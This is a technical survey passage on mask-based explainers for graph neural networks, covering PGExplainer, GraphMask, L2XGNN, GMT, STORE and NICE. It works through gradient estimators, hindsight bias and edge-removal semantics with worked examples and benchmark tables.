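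GNNExplainer shows selected examples from the real data. In molecules, the method picked out carbon rings, NH₂ and NO₂. In question-and-answer threads, it found two or three users who each replied to many others, as would be expected if a few experts answered most of the questions.

The comparison was a reasonable first test, but neither baseline was strong. Attention weights come from a separately trained network, so Att explains a different model from the one GNNExplainer explains. Grad measures how the loss changes only near the full graph, but this isn't always a problem. In the four-edge example, it scores $a$ and $b$ at 0.090, $c$ at 0.018 and $d$ at zero. This ranks the edges correctly and takes no more computation than a single update.

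Setting $K_M$ to the planted motif's size also made the task easier on the artificial datasets. This affects the subgraphs in the paper's illustrations more than the accuracy figures, which depend on the scores of individual edges. Lin and colleagues also used the motif's size in their tests a year later, but they left GNNExplainer's other settings untuned to imitate a user who doesn't know the answer.

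## Sampled masks and explainers trained on many graphs

GNNExplainer runs the model on one averaged mask, and the output may be unlike the model's output on any real subgraph. Other explainers draw random masks with values close to 0 or 1, so the model's input is closer to a real subgraph. Many of them also train a small neural network on many graphs to produce the masks, instead of starting a new search for every prediction.

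### Drawing nearly binary masks

The obvious way to draw a mask is to toss a coin for each edge, but a toss has no useful gradient. Raising an edge's probability slightly usually leaves the result of the toss unchanged. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, replaced the toss with a smooth function of the edge's parameter and a separate random number. For each edge, one draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

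$$m_e = \sigma\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \omega_e}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\omega_e$ is the edge's adjustable parameter and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature. Once $u$ is fixed, the mask value changes smoothly with $\omega_e$, so gradient descent can adjust it. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes the same kind of distribution, and the two-valued version goes by both "binary Concrete" and "Gumbel-sigmoid".

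As the temperature approaches 0, the draws become binary and keep the edge with probability $\sigma(\omega_e)$. As the temperature rises, all draws move towards 0.5. The table shows one draw, $u = 0.6$, for an edge with $\omega_e = 0.847$ (a keep probability of 0.7). The slope is the change in the mask value per unit change in $\omega_e$.

| Temperature | Mask value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.049 |
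| 1 | 0.778 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | 0.999996 | 0.00004 |

At a temperature of 5, the model receives an edge that is about half present. At 0.1 it receives a practically whole edge, but the slope is too small for this draw to guide the search. Other draws at the same temperature have very large slopes. For example, with $u = 0.31$, close to the point where the coin toss would flip, the mask value is 0.616 and the slope is 2.37. About four draws in five give a mask value within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so most of the gradient comes from a minority of draws and the estimate is noisy. A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

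### Gradients from hard masks

Two older estimators let the model run on hard masks throughout. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\omega\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x)\,\nabla_\omega \log P(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a random hard mask and $L(x)$ is the loss on its subgraph. With an independent toss for each edge, the gradient of $\log P(x)$ with respect to $\omega_e$ is simply $x_e - p_e$, the result of the toss minus its probability. The estimator therefore needs only the model's outputs and works even if the model has no gradients.

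The straight-through estimator also runs the model on a hard mask, but computes the gradient as if the step that rounds the mask to 0 or 1 weren't there. In the four-edge example with $a$ and $b$ each present with probability 0.5 and the other edges absent, the exact gradient of the average loss with respect to $\omega_a$ is −0.260. The four equally likely draws give these estimates of it:

| Edges drawn | Loss | REINFORCE | Straight-through |
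|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.049 | 0.024 | −0.059 |
| $a$ | 2.127 | 1.063 | 0 |
| $b$ | 2.127 | −1.063 | −1.101 |
| none | 2.127 | −1.063 | 0 |
| Average | 1.607 | −0.260 | −0.290 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.88 | 0.47 |

REINFORCE is unbiased, since its average equals the exact gradient, but it is so noisy that it takes more than a thousand draws to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the gradient. Subtracting the average loss, 1.607, from each loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to 0.37. Maddison and colleagues describe this kind of correction as the most important and widely used way to reduce the noise.

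The straight-through estimator is less noisy here but biased. It uses the model's slope at a hard mask instead of the actual change in loss from adding an edge, so more draws bring it closer to an incorrect value, −0.290.

Concrete masks typically give low-noise gradients at moderate temperatures, but the gradients are also biased if the aim is to minimise the average loss over hard subgraphs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the related estimator in GraphMask unbiased, which is true for the loss on the relaxed masks it draws, but that loss can differ from the loss on hard masks.

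Some recent methods use the sampled masks only to guide a later search. *RACE* (2026) looks for counterfactual explanations in graphs with several types of edges. It learns Gumbel-sigmoid masks, uses them to rank the edges, and deletes edges in batches while checking the model's output on the actual graph. It then restores deleted edges one at a time as long as the changed predictions stay changed.

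### PGExplainer

PGExplainer uses Concrete masks, but doesn't store a separate parameter for every edge. A small neural network with one hidden layer computes $\omega$ from the vectors that the trained GNN has already produced for the nodes:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j; z_v]\big)$$

The semicolons join vectors end to end. The left-hand version is for graph classification. The right-hand one explains the prediction at node $v$, so it includes that node's vector.

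For each training graph, the small network computes $\omega$ for every edge, the explainer draws several masks, and the frozen GNN runs on each masked graph. The loss is the cross-entropy between these outputs and the GNN's original prediction, plus penalties on size and undecided mask values. Backpropagation then updates the small network's weights, which all edges in all graphs share. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version of the PGExplainer paper. Luo, Zhao and colleagues used 30 passes over the training data and lowered the temperature during training, but found that relatively high temperatures worked well. They also proposed the penalty $\max(0, \sum_e m_e - B)$, which applies only when the mask exceeds the budget, but left it out of their main comparisons.

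Explaining a new graph takes one run of the GNN and one evaluation of the small network per edge. For a graph with $|E|$ edges, the time is $O(|E|)$, compared with $O(N|E|)$ for GNNExplainer with $N$ updates. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster, not counting its training. The gap was larger in *L2xGNN* (Serra and Niepert, 2022), where explaining 100 BA-2Motifs graphs took 227 seconds with GNNExplainer and 0.64 seconds with PGExplainer.

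Luo and colleagues trained the explainer on between one and 30 instances. With more instances, the explanations became more accurate and varied less between runs, but a few instances were enough for fairly good results. Random sampling beat a version with no randomness consistently on MUTAG and at moderate noise levels on Tree-Cycles.

PGExplainer cannot fit each graph separately, so two edges whose end nodes have the same vectors always get the same $\omega$. If a symmetric molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, GNNExplainer can select only one of them, but PGExplainer must score them equally. Training also fits the shared weights to the training graphs as a whole, so an unusual molecule may get a poor explanation, and PGExplainer does no further search to correct it.

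Reported accuracy for PGExplainer varies a great deal. Luo and colleagues found that its AUC on graph classification was up to 24.7% higher than the best competing method's. Serra and Niepert used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the motif) with recall (the share of the motif's edges that the explainer selects). On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer scored 27.7% and GNNExplainer 32.9%. On a set of molecules with a benzene ring and NO₂ as the motif, PGExplainer scored 54.9% and GNNExplainer 50.2%. PGExplainer's F1 score had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 points over five splits of the data, compared with one or two points for GNNExplainer, so a single training run is weak evidence of how well PGExplainer works.

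### Exact zeros and replacement messages in GraphMask

A Concrete mask value can come very close to 0 but never reaches it. An edge with a value of 0.01 still delivers 1% of its message, and a later layer of the GNN could amplify that. GraphMask avoids this with the *hard concrete* distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, developed for removing weights from neural networks. It stretches a Concrete draw $s$ to a slightly wider interval, from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$, and cuts off the ends:

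$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, every draw below 0.083 becomes exactly 0 and every draw above 0.917 becomes exactly 1. The draw of 0.925 in the temperature table would become 1. The probability that an edge's mask value is not zero has a simple formula,

$$P(m \ne 0) = \sigma\big(\omega - T\log(-\gamma/\zeta)\big)$$

which changes smoothly with $\omega$. Summing it over the edges gives the expected L0 count that GraphMask minimises.

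GraphMask also changes what happens to a dropped edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable if most of their edges disappear. They therefore replace a dropped message with a learned vector $b^{(k)}$, the same for every edge in layer $k$:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

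Here $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the original message from $u$ to $v$ and $z_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the mask value, or gate. If a node sums three messages of about 2 each, deleting one lowers the sum from about 6 to about 4, while replacing it with a learned value of 2 keeps the sum near 6.

GraphMask's replacement removes a message's content but keeps the edge. If a GNN only counts neighbours, GraphMask could replace every message and preserve the prediction, although deleting the edges would change it. The edges in a small GraphMask explanation are therefore not always enough to preserve the prediction when the other edges are deleted.

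Each layer has its own gates, so the explanation can show paths. In the three-node chain $a$–$b$–$c$, node $c$ influences the final value at $a$ through a message to $b$ in the first layer and a message from $b$ to $a$ in the second. The message from $c$ to $b$ in the second layer arrives too late to affect $a$. A mask with a single value for the edge $b$–$c$ can't keep the first-layer message from $c$ to $b$ while dropping the second-layer one.

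A small network computes each gate from the message and the vectors of the two nodes at that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues start with nearly all gates open, which they found essential for learning. One reason may be the problem in the four-edge example, where gradient descent missed the path $\{a, b\}$ when both edges started near 0. They also train the gates in stages, starting with the top layer and adding lower layers one at a time.

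### One update of the multiplier

GraphMask uses the tolerance form of the problem and turns the tolerance $\tau$ into a term with a variable weight $\mu$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\;\min_{\text{gates}}\;\; \text{expected count} + \mu\,(D - \tau)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, for example by KL divergence. Training adjusts the gates to lower the total and $\mu$ to raise it. When the difference exceeds the tolerance, $\mu$ grows, which increases the penalty on further difference. When the difference is below the tolerance, $\mu$ shrinks, so training can remove more edges.

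One update is enough to change the answer in the four-edge example. Suppose $\mu = 1$, the tolerance is 0.03, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues set it, and the KL divergence is 2.001 for the empty graph and 0.012 for $\{a, b\}$. Leaving out $-\mu\tau$, which is the same for every mask, the empty graph has a total of $0 + 2.001 = 2.001$ and $\{a, b\}$ has $2 + 0.012 = 2.012$. The empty graph wins, but it exceeds the tolerance by 1.971. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.01 then gives

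$$\mu \leftarrow 1 + 0.01 \times (2.001 - 0.03) = 1.0197$$

The total for the empty graph rises to 2.040 and the total for $\{a, b\}$ only to 2.013, so the path now has the lower total and meets the tolerance. After that, $\mu$ falls by about 0.0002 per step. In training, the gates change gradually rather than jumping to the best mask, and GraphMask updates $\mu$ with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each step.

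This mechanism seems not to work in the published code of PyTorch Geometric, a popular GNN library. In *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, each training step appears to create a new multiplier at 0.55, so the updates never accumulate. A function that keeps the weight positive then converts 0.55 to a fixed weight of about 1.01 on any loss above the tolerance. This makes it an ordinary penalty, with a weight that doesn't increase if the explanation keeps missing the tolerance.

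### Hindsight bias

The same code trains GraphMask from scratch for each prediction it explains, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues had warned against. They prefer amortisation, in which the network that sets the gates learns from many examples and then explains new ones without further training.

They tested the difference on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. A GNN had to decide whether there were more edges of one colour, say red, than of another, say blue, and it got every example right. It had to count all the red and blue edges, so they took those edges as the correct explanation whenever there were more red ones. But a subgraph with a single red edge is enough to preserve the answer "yes", because it has more red edges than blue.

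| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, trained on each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, trained on many examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the failure *hindsight bias*. A search with access to the final prediction can discard evidence the model used if a smaller set would have led to the same prediction. GraphMask's gates have no access to later layers or the final prediction. They cannot distinguish one red edge from another, so they have to keep all of them or none, and they also have to keep the blue edges, which are needed for graphs where blue edges outnumber red ones.

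The single red edge is the better explanation under the size-limited objective, so the experiment shows a weakness in the objective itself. The trained explainer does well because it can't minimise that objective freely on each graph.

A larger test used a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking names across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, most of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained it on each example separately, only 0.4% of the retained edges were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top one. Yet removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. The amortised version, trained on many examples together, therefore matches the effect of removing each layer much better. Its choices were also fairly consistent across five random seeds, with an agreement score of 0.65, where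 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared eight explainers. On node classification, GraphMask scored lowest on "edge pertinence" (0.43) and took almost four times as long as GNNExplainer. An amortised explainer should be fast once trained, so the long running time suggests the comparison used a version that trains on each prediction. If so, the result doesn't count against the amortised method.

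### Choosing a subgraph with a solver

PGExplainer and GraphMask sample each edge independently, so neither can guarantee exactly ten edges or a connected subgraph. L2XGNN, by Serra and Niepert, selects edges with a combinatorial solver. One GNN assigns a weight to every edge, the method adds random noise to the weights, and the solver returns a hard mask that satisfies the chosen constraint. A second GNN then predicts using only the selected edges.

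If the only constraint is a limit of $k$ edges, the solver takes the $k$ heaviest, which is optimal for those weights. For connected subgraphs, Serra and Niepert use a greedy procedure that starts with the heaviest edge and repeatedly adds the heaviest neighbouring one. The resulting subgraph is always connected but may not have the highest total weight. For example, with a limit of two edges on a chain with edge weights 5, 1, 4 and 4, the procedure selects the first two edges, which total 6, although the last two total 8.

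A solver's output jumps when the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. L2XGNN runs the solver a second time on weights shifted in the direction that should lower the loss, and compares the two answers. If $\theta$ holds the weights, $\epsilon$ the noise and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the hard mask, the approximate gradient is

$$\frac{1}{s}\Big[\mathrm{solve}(\theta+\epsilon) - \mathrm{solve}(\theta - s\,g+\epsilon)\Big]$$

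where $s$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose three edges have noisy weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and $k = 2$. The solver selects the first two, or $(1, 1, 0)$. If $g = (-0.3, 0.2, -0.1)$ and $s = 10$, the shifted weights are 3.9, −1.4 and 1.5, and the solver selects $(1, 0, 1)$. The approximate gradient is $(0, 0.1, -0.1)$, so a step downhill lowers the second edge's weight and raises the third's.

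Because both GNNs train together, L2XGNN is a self-explainable model and can't explain an existing one. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary GNNs on most of six real datasets. On BA-2Motifs, the version without the connectedness constraint reached an F1 score of 67.1%, with 94.7% recall and 52.1% precision. Precision was probably low because the explanations were large. Serra and Niepert chose the share of edges to keep from values between 40% and 70%, but only five or six of the roughly 25 edges in a BA-2Motifs graph belong to the motif, so even keeping 40% limits precision to about 55%.

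### An explainer for changing graphs

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) presents X-StrGNN, a trained explainer for the detector StrGNN. StrGNN flags suspicious edges, such as fraudulent payments, in graphs that change over time. It examines an edge's neighbourhood in several successive snapshots of the graph, turns each snapshot into a vector, and passes the sequence through a recurrent network.

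X-StrGNN assigns a mask value to each message in the neighbourhood and to each snapshot, so it can indicate which interactions mattered and when. A trained network produces both kinds of values. For the edges, it uses Concrete masks with a temperature that falls from 5.0 to 0.5. The loss rewards edges that preserve the detector's decision on their own and change it when removed, and a separate term rewards choosing a snapshot whose removal changes the decision.

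When every mask value is 1, the detector's output is the same as without the explainer. Nekka and colleagues confirmed this on a network of messages among 1,899 users, where the detection AUC stayed at 0.8750 and no score changed by more than about one ten-millionth. They attribute this to using the original node degrees in the masked model, but recalculated degrees would be identical when every mask value is 1. GNNExplainer's mask also leaves the output unchanged in that case. Fixing the degrees matters at other mask values, because it prevents the removal of one edge from changing the weights on the rest. Adding the explainer therefore doesn't harm detection, though its explanations could still be wrong.

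They compared several methods with a budget of 20% of the edges and three random seeds. "Characterisation" is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and one minus Fid−, after dividing both fidelity scores by the drop in probability from masking all the evidence. The snapshot score compares removing the chosen snapshot with removing a random one. Stability is the rank correlation between edge scores before and after a slight change to the input.

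| Method | Characterisation | Snapshot score | Stability | Milliseconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 1.842 | 0.405 | 1.79 |
| Separate mask search for each edge | 0.383 | 0.836 | 0.538 | 177.97 |
| X-StrGNN | 0.286 | 1.601 | 0.913 | 0.66 |

X-StrGNN is about 270 times faster than the separate searches and much more stable, but its edge explanations are less faithful. It takes about one second to explain all 1,653 test edges, compared with five minutes for the searches, not counting the time to train the explainer. Multiplying gradients by inputs takes under two milliseconds and scored higher than X-StrGNN on average for both edges and snapshots, but X-StrGNN's results varied so much between seeds that these differences could be due to chance.

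An explainer can also be highly stable because it depends too little on the detector. After Nekka and colleagues randomized the detector's weights, X-StrGNN's edge scores still had a correlation of 0.272 with the original scores. None of the methods found small sufficient explanations. With only the edges X-StrGNN selected, the detector's probability fell 74% as much as it did with all the evidence masked. Even with the separate searches, the figure was 56%.

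## Where fractional masks mislead

A soft mask leads to a good subgraph only if the model's output on a partly masked graph reliably predicts its output on real subgraphs, and often it doesn't. A GNN may treat an edge with a mask value of 0.5 quite differently from an edge that is present half the time, and even "removing" an edge can mean two different things. Some of these problems disappear once a cutoff turns the mask into a subgraph, but others affect hard masks just as much.

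### The average graph and the average prediction

If mask values are probabilities, a mask describes a collection of random subgraphs, and its natural output is the model's average prediction over them. GNNExplainer instead runs the model once on the average graph, a step that Jensen's inequality doesn't justify. Many self-explainable GNNs do the same. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call the average prediction the *subgraph multilinear extension*:

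$$F(m) = \sum_{G_S \subseteq G} f(G_S) \prod_{e \in G_S} m_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1 - m_e)$$

Here $f(G_S)$ stands for the model's class probabilities on the subgraph. The two products give the probability of drawing $G_S$ when each edge $e$ is kept independently with probability $m_e$. $F$ is called "multilinear" because it is linear in each mask value when the others are fixed. Computing $F$ exactly for a soft mask over $M$ edges can take $2^M$ runs of the model.

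In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a GNN classifies graphs by whether they contain a house or a cycle. The mask allows four subgraphs, with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The average of the model's predictions on these subgraphs favours "house". But the model predicts "cycle" for the average graph, which has fractional edges and matches none of the four subgraphs.

The four-edge example, with logit $z = -2 + 5ab + c$, can produce the same reversal. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have mask values of 0.65 and the other edges have 0. The path is complete in 42% of the random subgraphs, where the probability of "yes" is 0.953. In the rest, the path is broken and the probability is 0.119. The average probability is 0.471, so the answer is "no". On the average graph, the logit is $-2 + 5 \times 0.65 \times 0.65 = 0.11$, which gives a probability of 0.528 and the answer "yes".

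The two outputs agree for every mask only if the model is linear in the adjacency matrix. Chen and colleagues prove that even a GNN without nonlinear functions fails this condition if it has more than one layer. It fails because a message can cross the same edge in two layers, so the average graph applies that edge's mask value twice.

Their remedy is GMT, a self-explainable model with two versions. GMT-sam draws $t$ random subgraphs, runs the predictor on each and averages the predictions. With two classes, the error of this average is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-t\epsilon^2/4}$. This bound is weak at practical sample sizes, since guaranteeing a 95% chance of an error below 0.1 would require about 1,200 subgraphs. In the experiments, a moderate number was enough, and Chen and colleagues warn that too many can interfere with training.

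GMT-lin takes less computation. It applies the mask in only one round of message passing and leaves the edges unmasked in the others, which makes a linear GNN's output linear in the mask. But an edge with a mask value of 0 still carries messages in the other rounds, so the prediction doesn't come from the selected subgraph alone.

The table shows how well each method's edge scores for GIN models matched the planted or annotated explanation, measured by AUC in percent. MNIST-75sp contains graphs made from images of handwritten digits. In Spurious-Motif, the base graph is a misleading clue to the label, and a higher bias makes the clue stronger in training.

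| Method | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, bias 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| GSAT | 98.9 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
| GMT-lin | 98.4 | 99.9 | 83.0 | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| GMT-sam | 99.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 73.5 |

The comparison with GSAT is the most informative, because GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explain separately trained GNNs and most of their scores come from earlier papers. GMT-sam improves on GSAT by up to 11 points, mainly on the harder datasets. But GMT-lin does better than GMT-sam at the highest bias and has a higher AUC on three of the four datasets of graphs with spatial coordinates. A closer approximation to the average prediction therefore doesn't always produce a better explanation.

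After training GMT-sam, Chen and colleagues freeze the part that selects edges and train a new predictor that needs only one run per graph. At a bias of 0.5, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 60.1%. The same retraining left GSAT at about 47%, which suggests that the edges GMT-sam selected were more useful for predicting the label than GSAT's.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a prediction changes when the mask changes at random, which they call counterfactual fidelity. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT scored two to three times lower than a method that averages over 10 or 100 random subgraphs. They take low sensitivity as a sign that the mask has little to do with the prediction. High sensitivity is weaker evidence of a good explanation, because an erratic model would also score well.

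GMT has to be trained from the start, so it can't explain an existing GNN. Post-hoc explainers can reduce the same problem by sampling nearly binary masks, as PGExplainer does.

### Half an edge is new to the model

A GNN trained on ordinary molecules has only processed bonds that are fully present, so its training did not determine how it should respond when a soft mask gives bonds weights such as 0.3 or 0.9. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect on BA-2Motifs. They trained a GCN on ordinary graphs, then gave one weight to all motif edges and another to all other edges, and varied the two weights. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1.

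In one example, the GCN classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.3. An explainer ought to find this mask, since it favours exactly the planted motif, but the performance loss would penalise it heavily.

Chen and colleagues' method, STORE, explains a substitute GNN that has learned to handle fractional weights:

1. Train an explainer on the original GNN and select the top 90% of edges in each training graph.
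2. Copy each graph, giving the selected edges random weights from a higher range and the other edges random weights from a lower one.
3. Train a substitute GNN, the *surrogate*, on the original graphs and the weighted copies, using the true labels.
4. Train the explainer again on the surrogate, then repeat the process with the top 70% and the top 50%.

The weights come from two normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1, one for selected edges and one for unselected edges. If the means are 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.09, so that a selected edge receives a lower weight than an unselected one only about once in a thousand draws.

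After the change to the surrogate, AUC rose in 46 of 50 combinations of five explainers, five datasets and two GNN designs. The table gives the results for two explainers on GCNs before and after the change. In the last two datasets, a molecule's label depends on a carbonyl group together with either an alkane chain or fluorine.

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane–carbonyl | Fluoride–carbonyl |
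|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.515 → 0.528 | 0.707 → 0.720 | 0.604 → 0.595 | 0.650 → 0.686 | 0.640 → 0.647 |
| PGExplainer | 0.672 → 0.758 | 0.533 → 0.774 | 0.541 → 0.662 | 0.778 → 0.801 | 0.784 → 0.802 |

GNNExplainer gained little from the surrogate, and on BA-2Motifs it stayed close to guessing. PGExplainer gained much more, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation on BA-2Motifs of 0.33 without the surrogate and 0.23 with it. Chen and colleagues trained a new GNN for each of the ten random seeds, whereas the original tests of both explainers used a single GNN.

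These gains seem to come from the guided weights, which train the surrogate to rely on the edges that the first explainer ranked highly. Exposure to fractional weights alone doesn't explain the gains. When the copies had random weights, unrelated to the explainer's ranking, PGExplainer's AUC was 0.631 on BA-2Motifs and 0.513 on MUTAG, slightly below its scores with no surrogate.

The surrogate may work differently from the GNN that the user wanted to understand, which is a reason for caution. On MUTAG, the original GCN remained accurate when the annotated edges had low weights and the rest had high ones, which suggests that it relied on other parts of the molecule. The surrogate was better than the GCN at predicting from the annotated edges alone. An explanation of the surrogate could therefore match the annotations more closely but describe the original model less well.

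The surrogate and the original model gave the same answer on 94% of BA-2Motifs test graphs, 83% of fluoride–carbonyl molecules and 80% of MUTAG molecules. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 66% of MUTAG molecules, so the surrogate preserves much of the original's behaviour. But for one MUTAG molecule in five, STORE would be explaining a prediction that the original model didn't make.

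Chen and colleagues prove that the original and the surrogate share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and each graph has only one valid explanation. A molecule with two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, does not meet the second condition.

### Messages that shrink from layer to layer

A mask also makes a GNN's messages smaller. *NICE* calls the cumulative effect *scale drift*. Let $S^{(l)}$ be the mean squared length of the messages in layer $l$, and let $\eta_e^{(l)}$ be edge $e$'s share of the total squared length. Masking then has the bound

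$$\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{masked}}}{S^{(l)}} \;\le\; 1 - \sum_e (1 - m_e^2)\,\eta_e^{(l)}$$

If every mask value is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25. The paper then adds up the logarithms of the shrinkage over $L$ layers. If one edge has mask value $m$ and at least a share $\eta$ of the total in every layer, this sum is at least $-L \log[1 - (1 - m^2)\eta]$, which grows in proportion to depth.

The proof holds each layer's inputs fixed, so it describes the layers separately rather than one complete run of a masked model. The three-node chain $a$–$b$–$c$, with features 1, 2 and 4 and simple sums, shows what a complete run can look like. Here both edges have a mask value of 0.5:

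| Layer | Mean squared message, no mask | With the mask | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 25% |
| 2 | 35.75 | 4.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 195.25 | 12.41 | 6% |

The messages shrink further in each layer, but more slowly than if they were repeatedly multiplied by 0.25, which would leave 25%, 6% and then 2%. Each node also keeps its own value, which the mask doesn't change.

The shrinkage alone can change a prediction, making it look more fragile than it is. After two layers, the mask lowers the value at $a$ from 10 to 4.25. If the model predicts "yes" above 5, the prediction becomes "no". Deleting the edge $b$–$c$ completely and keeping $a$–$b$ whole gives 6, so the prediction stays "yes".

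To rule out bad edge scores as the cause, *NICE* used correct explanations as masks, with a 1 on every annotated bond and a 0 on every other. The GNN's vector for the whole graph still moved away from the original, and the mean message length fell throughout the network, in both GCNs and GINs. Some of this fall occurs because the mean counts every removed message as a zero. On the mutagenicity data, the annotated bonds make up less than 4% of the edges on average, so the mean would fall steeply even if the remaining messages kept their full length. In later layers, nodes that receive fewer messages also tend to send smaller ones, at least in a GNN that sums messages.

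The proposed alternative replaces part of each message with noise instead of shrinking it. For a message $x$, the method draws a vector $\epsilon$ of the same length in a random direction and sends

$$\sqrt{m}\,x + \sqrt{1-m}\;\epsilon$$

The message is intact at $m = 1$ and entirely replaced by noise at $m = 0$. The expected squared length of the result is the same for every $m$. For example, the message $(3, 4)$ has squared length 25. With $m = 0.25$, the result has squared length of about 42.3 if the noise is $(0, 5)$ and about 7.7 if it is $(0, -5)$, which average to 25.

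NICE then looks for a mask with a small sum that preserves the predicted class's probability under this noise. At each step, it takes 16 draws of the noise and penalises both the average drop in log-probability and its variation between draws. A final stage gradually raises the mask from 0 to its learned values and scores each edge by how much restoring it reduces the loss along the way.

The comparison covers explanations of GINs on eight sets of molecules. F1 measures how well the top 30% of edges match the annotations, while AUC uses the full ranking. Both are in percent.

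| Annotated explanation | GNNExplainer F1 | PGExplainer F1 | NICE F1 | GNNExplainer AUC | PGExplainer AUC | NICE AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO₂ and NH₂ groups | 31.8 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Benzene ring | 25.9 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 86.6 |
| Alkane chain and carbonyl | 32.2 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Fluorine and carbonyl | 31.0 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
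| Indole (two fused rings) | 42.2 | 46.7 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 82.9 |
| Patterns that disrupt drug screening | 39.0 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 58.1 | 64.4 | 76.5 |
| Rings, if more than four | 51.5 | 52.7 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 45.8 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 69.2 | 84.2 |

NICE has the highest AUC on every set and the highest F1 on all but one, where GNNExplainer leads. Its advantage over PGExplainer is small on some of the older benchmarks and much larger on the last four sets. The table doesn't show how much of NICE's lead is due to the noise, because NICE also has a different loss and a different way of scoring edges. The ablation tests remove parts of the loss, but none of them runs the full method with ordinary masking.

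A more direct test applies noise and masking to the same edges. On the ring-counting task, when the correct explanation was left intact, masking the other edges lowered the predicted class's log-probability by 0.57, while adding noise to them lowered it by 0.02. But noise lowered it by just 0.04 when a random selection of edges of the same size was left intact, so it barely distinguishes the right edges from random ones on this task. On four other datasets, noise usually kept the graph's vector closer to the original than masking did, but damaged the prediction more in six of eight comparisons.

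### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Even a mask value of exactly 0 keeps the edge in the graph and only multiplies its message by 0. Deleting the edge also makes the model recompute everything that depends on which edges exist, such as node degrees and attention weights. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) call the first intervention *message-channel suppression* and the second *structural deletion*.

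Their example is a node that averages the messages from three neighbours, so each message has a weight of 1/3. If two of the edges are masked out, the remaining message has a weight of 1 under deletion but still 1/3 under suppression. Suppose the messages are 3, 6 and 9, and only the 9 remains. The node's value is 6 on the whole graph, 9 after deletion and 3 after suppression. If a higher value favours the predicted class, the two missing edges look like evidence against the prediction under deletion and evidence for it under suppression.

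Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions agree if the readout depends only on the final node vectors and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must leave the aggregate unchanged. Second, the weight on each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. GCNs and attention networks fail the second, and a plain mean fails the first because zero messages still count in the denominator.

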